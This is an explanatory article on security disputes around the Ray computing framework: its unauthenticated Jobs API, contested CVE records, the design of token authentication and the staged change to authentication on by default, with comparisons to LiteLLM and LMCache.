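Anyscale acknowledged that the check can produce false negatives and false positives. It can miss an exposed Ray port when a firewall or router forwards a differently numbered outside port to it, because the server tests only the port numbers on the list. It can also flag an open port that belongs to another program or requires a login, because it doesn't check what is answering. By default, Anyscale's server connects from the internet, so an "OK" doesn't rule out access from the user's own office network. Users could run the server themselves to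 test other routes. Anyscale planned to include the check in Ray 2.11, expected that April.

The tool tests who can reach the cluster, which Anyscale had always held to be what matters. But it helps only people who already suspect a problem. According to Oligo, the industry experts it consulted had not known that Ray's dashboard included the Jobs API and had not heard of the CVE record.

### A disputed name

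Oligo has used "shadow vulnerability" in two senses. In its report on Ray, the term means a CVE that "doesn’t show up in static scans" but can still lead to a breach. Six months later, Lumelsky and Elbaz defined it as a weakness that allows unauthorized or unintended use of an application and does not have a CVE. They give Ray as an example, even though its weakness has a CVE. The remedies also differ, because a weakness without a CVE needs someone to issue one, while a disputed record needs databases to handle it correctly.

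Brian Martin helps run VulnDB, a vulnerability database independent of the CVE Program. In *Shadow, Ghost, and Phantasmawhatever Vulnerabilities* (2026), written under the name Jericho, he regards the term "shadow vulnerability" as marketing for a problem as old as CVE itself. The CVE list had 321 records when it began in September 1999, though at least 3,700 vulnerabilities were known. VulnDB now holds more than 116,000 vulnerabilities that have no CVE, which Martin calls "non-CVE" vulnerabilities.

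Martin also objects to the idea that documented insecure behavior should get a CVE. Another Oligo post, which Martin quotes, pointed out that NumPy, a widely used Python package for numerical work, had no CVE for a setting that can let a malicious file run code. Martin replied that NumPy's documentation warns about this setting, and that if every such option needed a CVE, so would every router that offers an unencrypted connection as a non-default choice, which would make the list too noisy to use.

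The historical objection hardly applies to Ray, which had a CVE record within a day of Bishop Fox's advisory. The argument about documentation is stronger, since Ray's instructions did tell users to keep their clusters on a secure network. But Martin's complaint is about "opt-in insecure behavior", such as a NumPy setting that a programmer has to choose, whereas Ray's Jobs API had no login by default. Users did choose, or inherit from a template, whether other machines could reach it.

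Oligo's earlier sense of "shadow vulnerability" does describe what happened to Ray in 2024, at least for people whose scanners relied on OSV or GitHub. For most versions it stopped being accurate on 30 September 2025, when GitHub reviewed its advisory, but it still fits Ray 2.50 and 2.51.

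## From optional to default authentication, and the argument over insecure defaults

Ray 2.52.0, released on 26 November 2025, was the first version with a built-in way to reject jobs from unauthenticated users, but the check was off by default. The security company VulnCheck issued a CVE record for that default the same day and withdrew the record six days later at MITRE's request.

### How token authentication works

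A token is a string of characters that works like a password for programs. Every machine in a Ray cluster and everyone who uses it shares the same one. Ray's *Token Authentication*, a guide to the design, describes how the check works:

1. An administrator sets the variable `RAY_AUTH_MODE` to `token` on every machine before starting the cluster.
2. Ray looks for the token in two other settings, and then in a file in the user's home directory. If a script starts a new cluster on the user's own machine and there is no token, Ray generates one and saves it in that file. For a cluster of several machines, the user normally generates the token with a command and copies it to each of them.
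3. Ray's client programs attach the token to every request.
4. The service that receives a request compares the token with the one the cluster started with, and refuses the request if the token is missing or wrong.

Bishop Fox's 2023 test requests included no credentials, so they would fail at the last step. Users following Ray's Kubernetes instructions test this by submitting a job without a token, and should get the error "401 Unauthorized".

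In 2023, Anyscale worried that a login might protect only part of Ray. *Introducing Token-Based Authentication for Ray* (Saglam, 2025) describes a single token that protects the dashboard, the public interfaces and the internal services through which Ray's components communicate. The main weakness is that developers must add the token check by hand to each new web service they build into Ray, so they could release one without it.

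The token has limits, several of which Ray's user guide acknowledges. It never expires, and a cluster keeps the same one for as long as it runs. Ray stores the token unencrypted in the user's home directory and sends it unencrypted over ordinary HTTP, so anyone who can observe the traffic can copy it and submit jobs. The guide tells users to add encryption, for example with an SSH tunnel, before they expose a cluster over a network.

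For a team, the most serious limitation is probably that everyone shares one token. Ray can check that a request includes the token but can't identify who sent it, and, as with mutual TLS, every user gets the same full access. To remove a former member's access, the administrator has to restart the cluster with a new token and give that token to everyone else.

Saglam announced five days before the release that token authentication would "ship as an opt-out to ease migration". An opt-out feature is on until the user turns it off, but this one did nothing until the user set `RAY_AUTH_MODE`. Saglam probably meant "opt-in", since he or she promised in the next sentence that token authentication would become the default in later releases. In August 2026, Saglam called it "currently opt-in". A reader who took the announcement literally could have upgraded to 2.52.0 and wrongly assumed that the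 cluster now required a token.

### The second disputed record

VulnCheck, one of the organizations that can issue CVE numbers, assigned CVE-2025-34351 to Ray 2.52.0 because token authentication was off by default, which left the dashboard and the Jobs API open to anyone who could reach them. It credited Jonathan Leitschuh, who a few months earlier had persuaded OSV's maintainers to restore disputed records. VulnCheck's *Anyscale Ray v2.52.0 Token Authentication Disabled by Default Insecure Configuration* gives the flaw a score of 9.3 and classifies it as CWE-1188, the code for insecure default settings. It notes that Anyscale planned to change the default in a future release.

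On 2 December, VulnCheck replaced the description with a rejection notice, which NVD reproduces. According to the notice, MITRE requested the rejection under the CVE Program's dispute policy because the record "did not identify a valid vulnerability based on the vendor's product security model". The notice doesn't name who raised the dispute, but the reason matches Anyscale's argument from 2023. A later version of the notice adds that the record conflicts with CVE-2023-48022.

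These two reasons are hard to reconcile. If an open Jobs API is not a valid vulnerability, the CVE Program should arguably have rejected CVE-2023-48022 too. If CVE-2023-48022 already covers the problem, the new record was a duplicate, like CVE-2024-57000 before it. Duplication is a good reason to withdraw a record, but it doesn't make the record invalid.

VulnCheck's 2025 record also described a slightly different situation from the 2023 record. In 2023, Ray had no built-in token check for users to turn on, whereas version 2.52.0 had one but shipped with it off. Under the CVE Program's newer rules on insecure defaults, the case for a CVE number was, if anything, stronger for the 2025 record.

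Much the same objection led to opposite outcomes for the two records. The first stayed in the list with a tag and a note, so readers could learn of both the flaw and Anyscale's objection. The second was rejected and lost its description, and NVD omits rejected records from its search results by default.

Other databases were slow to reflect the CVE Program's withdrawal of the record. OSV's *CVE-2025-34351* (2025) still contained the original description and score after it was modified in February 2026, and GitLab's *CVE-2025-34351* (2025) was still online in May. Ray users could therefore find a warning that the CVE Program had withdrawn, whereas in 2024 they could miss a warning because databases had dropped a record that the program had kept.

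### An attack from inside the boundary

Ray 2.52.0 also fixed CVE-2025-62593, a flaw that let a malicious web page run commands on a developer's computer. Many developers test their programs on a Ray cluster that runs on their own machine. The cluster's dashboard normally listens only on the loopback address, but the developer's web browser can still reach it.

Browsers normally limit what a page from one site can do with a service at another address. According to Saglam, the researchers who found the flaw got around this with DNS rebinding, which makes the browser treat the attacker's site and the local Ray dashboard as the same site. Ray also rejected requests whose identifying label showed that they came from a browser, but Firefox and Safari let a page change that label. Chrome does not, so the attack didn't work there. A developer using Firefox or Safari could be attacked just by visiting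 the page or loading a malicious advertisement.

SC Media's *Critical vulnerability in Ray framework allows remote code execution* (2026) reports that the flaw has a severity score of 9.4 and that attackers could also use it against Ray clusters on neighboring machines. CISA added the flaw to its list of exploited vulnerabilities on 17 August 2026, almost nine months after the fix, and gave US federal civilian agencies until 20 August to deal with it. The Next Web's *CISA orders a three-day patch after a flaw in the Ray AI* notes that CISA does not publish details of the attacks that lead to such listings.

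CISA does not appear to have ever listed CVE-2023-48022. It was still missing from the list in October 2025, and The Next Web pointed out that the flaw CISA added in August 2026, CVE-2025-62593, was not the one behind the earlier attacks on Ray. This is consistent with Leitschuh's explanation that CISA lists only flaws with a clear remedy, since users could fix CVE-2025-62593 by upgrading. But an agency that met CISA's deadline by installing Ray 2.52.0 would still have had a Jobs API that ran code for anyone who could reach it, unless the agency also turned on token authentication.

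The browser attack is strong evidence against relying on a network boundary alone. A developer could keep Ray off the internet and block every incoming connection, as Anyscale required, and still be vulnerable, because the malicious request comes from the developer's own computer. Requiring a token would stop the request, because the web page can't read or guess the token. Saglam recommends tokens on development machines for this reason, and calls isolation and authentication "complementary controls, not alternatives to each other".

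The boundary still protects against other attacks. Most of the intruders Oligo described needed a cluster reachable from the internet, so a working firewall would have stopped them.

### The change of default

In August 2026, Saglam wrote that Anyscale was working on making token authentication the default and would say more about the timing later. By mid-November, Ray's documentation stated that version 2.59 turns on token authentication by default for local clusters and version 2.61 extends this to all clusters. The table shows what happens when the user does not set `RAY_AUTH_MODE`.

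| How the user starts Ray | 2.52 | 2.59 | 2.61 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A script starts a new cluster on the user's own machine | No check | Check on; Ray creates a token if needed | Check on; Ray creates a token if needed |
| `ray start --head`, with a token already on the machine | No check | Check on | Check on |
| `ray start --head`, with no token | No check | No check, but Ray logs a warning | Ray refuses to start |

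It isn't clear whether Ray 2.59 has been released. The release notes *Ray-2.56.1* date from July 2026, and in late October Ray's installation guide used version 2.57.0 in an example. Ray took about eight months to go from 2.52 to 2.56.1. At that pace, 2.59 would come out around the end of 2026 and 2.61 in the spring of 2027. Teams have to enable the authentication check themselves until they install one of these versions.

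The first step mainly protects developers' own machines, where CVE-2025-62593 was a danger. The change is also easiest there, because all of a user's programs can read the token from the same file. The first step does less for clusters of several machines, including the kind that attackers had been using to mine cryptocurrency. When administrators set up such a cluster by hand, they start its head node with `ray start --head`, which in Ray 2.59 turns authentication on only if it finds a token. A newly rented cloud machine usually won't have one, but a machine where the same user has already run Ray locally may have one saved. Two head nodes with the same configuration could therefore differ in whether authentication is on.

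Worker nodes can cause the opposite problem. In Ray 2.59, a worker ignores any token it has unless `RAY_AUTH_MODE` is set to `token`, so it can't connect to a head node that has turned on token authentication automatically. An administrator can fix this by setting the variable to `token` on every worker, but could also restore the cluster by disabling authentication on the head node.

Version 2.61 removes this inconsistency by requiring every node and client to have the same token, unless the user turns authentication off everywhere. If the settings don't match, the connection fails rather than falling back to running without authentication.

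This will disrupt some working systems. According to Ray's documentation for 2.61, monitoring tools will need the token to collect performance data unless the administrator exempts that data from the check. Teams that run Ray on Spark, another system for distributed computing, must copy the token to every machine themselves. Even turning authentication off can cause trouble for teams that put a login proxy in front of the dashboard, as Bishop Fox recommended in 2023. If the proxy adds its own authorization header to requests, Ray will reject them until the team configures the proxy to remove the header.

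### Who should make Ray safe?

Supporters of safe defaults argue that the vendor should do this work once, because many users will never change the default settings. *Off Guard* (Shriki, 2026) reports some evidence for this from the security company Wiz, which studied LiteLLM, a gateway that passes an organization's requests to AI models and holds the keys to its accounts with model providers. Of 3,074 LiteLLM installations open to the internet, 9.6 percent, or about 295, either accepted the default administrator key or required no login. Wiz counted these two groups together, so the figure doesn't show how many operators had set up a login but kept the default key.

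LiteLLM's operators could have set a private key, whereas Ray had no comparable login before 2.52.0. Running submitted code is also a much smaller part of LiteLLM than of Ray. LiteLLM lets administrators add custom Python checks to the requests it handles, and Wiz found that anyone with administrator access could use this feature to take over the machine. This flaw was assigned CVE-2026-59821. LiteLLM also gave every visitor administrator rights if the operator had not configured a login. Its developers fixed both problems together, but the1 second has no separate CVE record.

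Wiz's research also partly supports Anyscale's worry about false confidence. LiteLLM had a separate login check for the interface that connects AI models to outside tools, and that check accepted any made-up token. Wiz confirmed that hundreds of installations were vulnerable, and CISA added the flaw to its list. Even an operator with a strong private key could have been a victim. Ray's developers could make a similar mistake by forgetting to add the token check to a new web service. This is a good reason to test the login and keep the firewall, but it doesn't justify leaving out the login, because LiteLLM would have been open to everyone without one.

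A flaw in LMCache, which speeds up language-model servers by storing data for reuse, is closer to the Ray case. According to The Hacker News' *Unpatched Critical LMCache Flaw Lets Unauthenticated Attackers Run Code Remotely* (2026), one of LMCache's modes runs a server that requires no login, and an attacker can run code on it with a single message. The server listens only on the local machine by default, but LMCache's own Kubernetes example opens it on every network interface, so the safe default may not protect users who copy the example. Oligo made a similar complaint about Ray's deployment templates. JFrog, the security company that found the flaw, scored it 9.8 for servers that other machines can reach. No fixed version was available on 7 October 2026.

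Unlike Ray, LMCache isn't meant to run code sent to it, but it does because its server unpacks messages in a Python format that can carry code. Its developers could fix this by switching to a safer format, even without adding a login. Ray's developers have no equivalent fix and can only control who submits code to the Jobs API.

The platform that hosts Ray can also provide the protection, though this helps only teams that use such a platform. Red Hat's OpenShift AI 3.0 automatically blocks network traffic from outside each Ray cluster, requires mutual TLS between the cluster's components, and lets users open the dashboard through their existing OpenShift login. Because each user already has an account, the platform can tell users apart, which isn't possible with Ray's shared token.

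The usual argument against changing a default is that it breaks existing systems. Cloudflare limited this problem when it changed the default for AI Gateway, its service for managing requests to AI models. *Cloudflare AI Gateway Makes Authentication One-Way* (2026) reports that new gateways require authentication, and customers can't turn it off again through the dashboard or API. Cloudflare can apply a rule to new gateways only, because it runs the service. Ray's developers don't run their users' clusters, and the new default will apply to both old and new projects when they upgrade.

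Giving users time to prepare is reasonable, but it means many new clusters will start without the token check. If Ray keeps to its recent release pace, about a year and a half will pass between the check's release and version 2.61, which turns it on everywhere by default. From then on, anyone who wants an open cluster will have to turn the check off on every node and client. Brian Martin's objection to CVE records for insecure behavior that users choose would then apply to Ray much better than it did in 2023.
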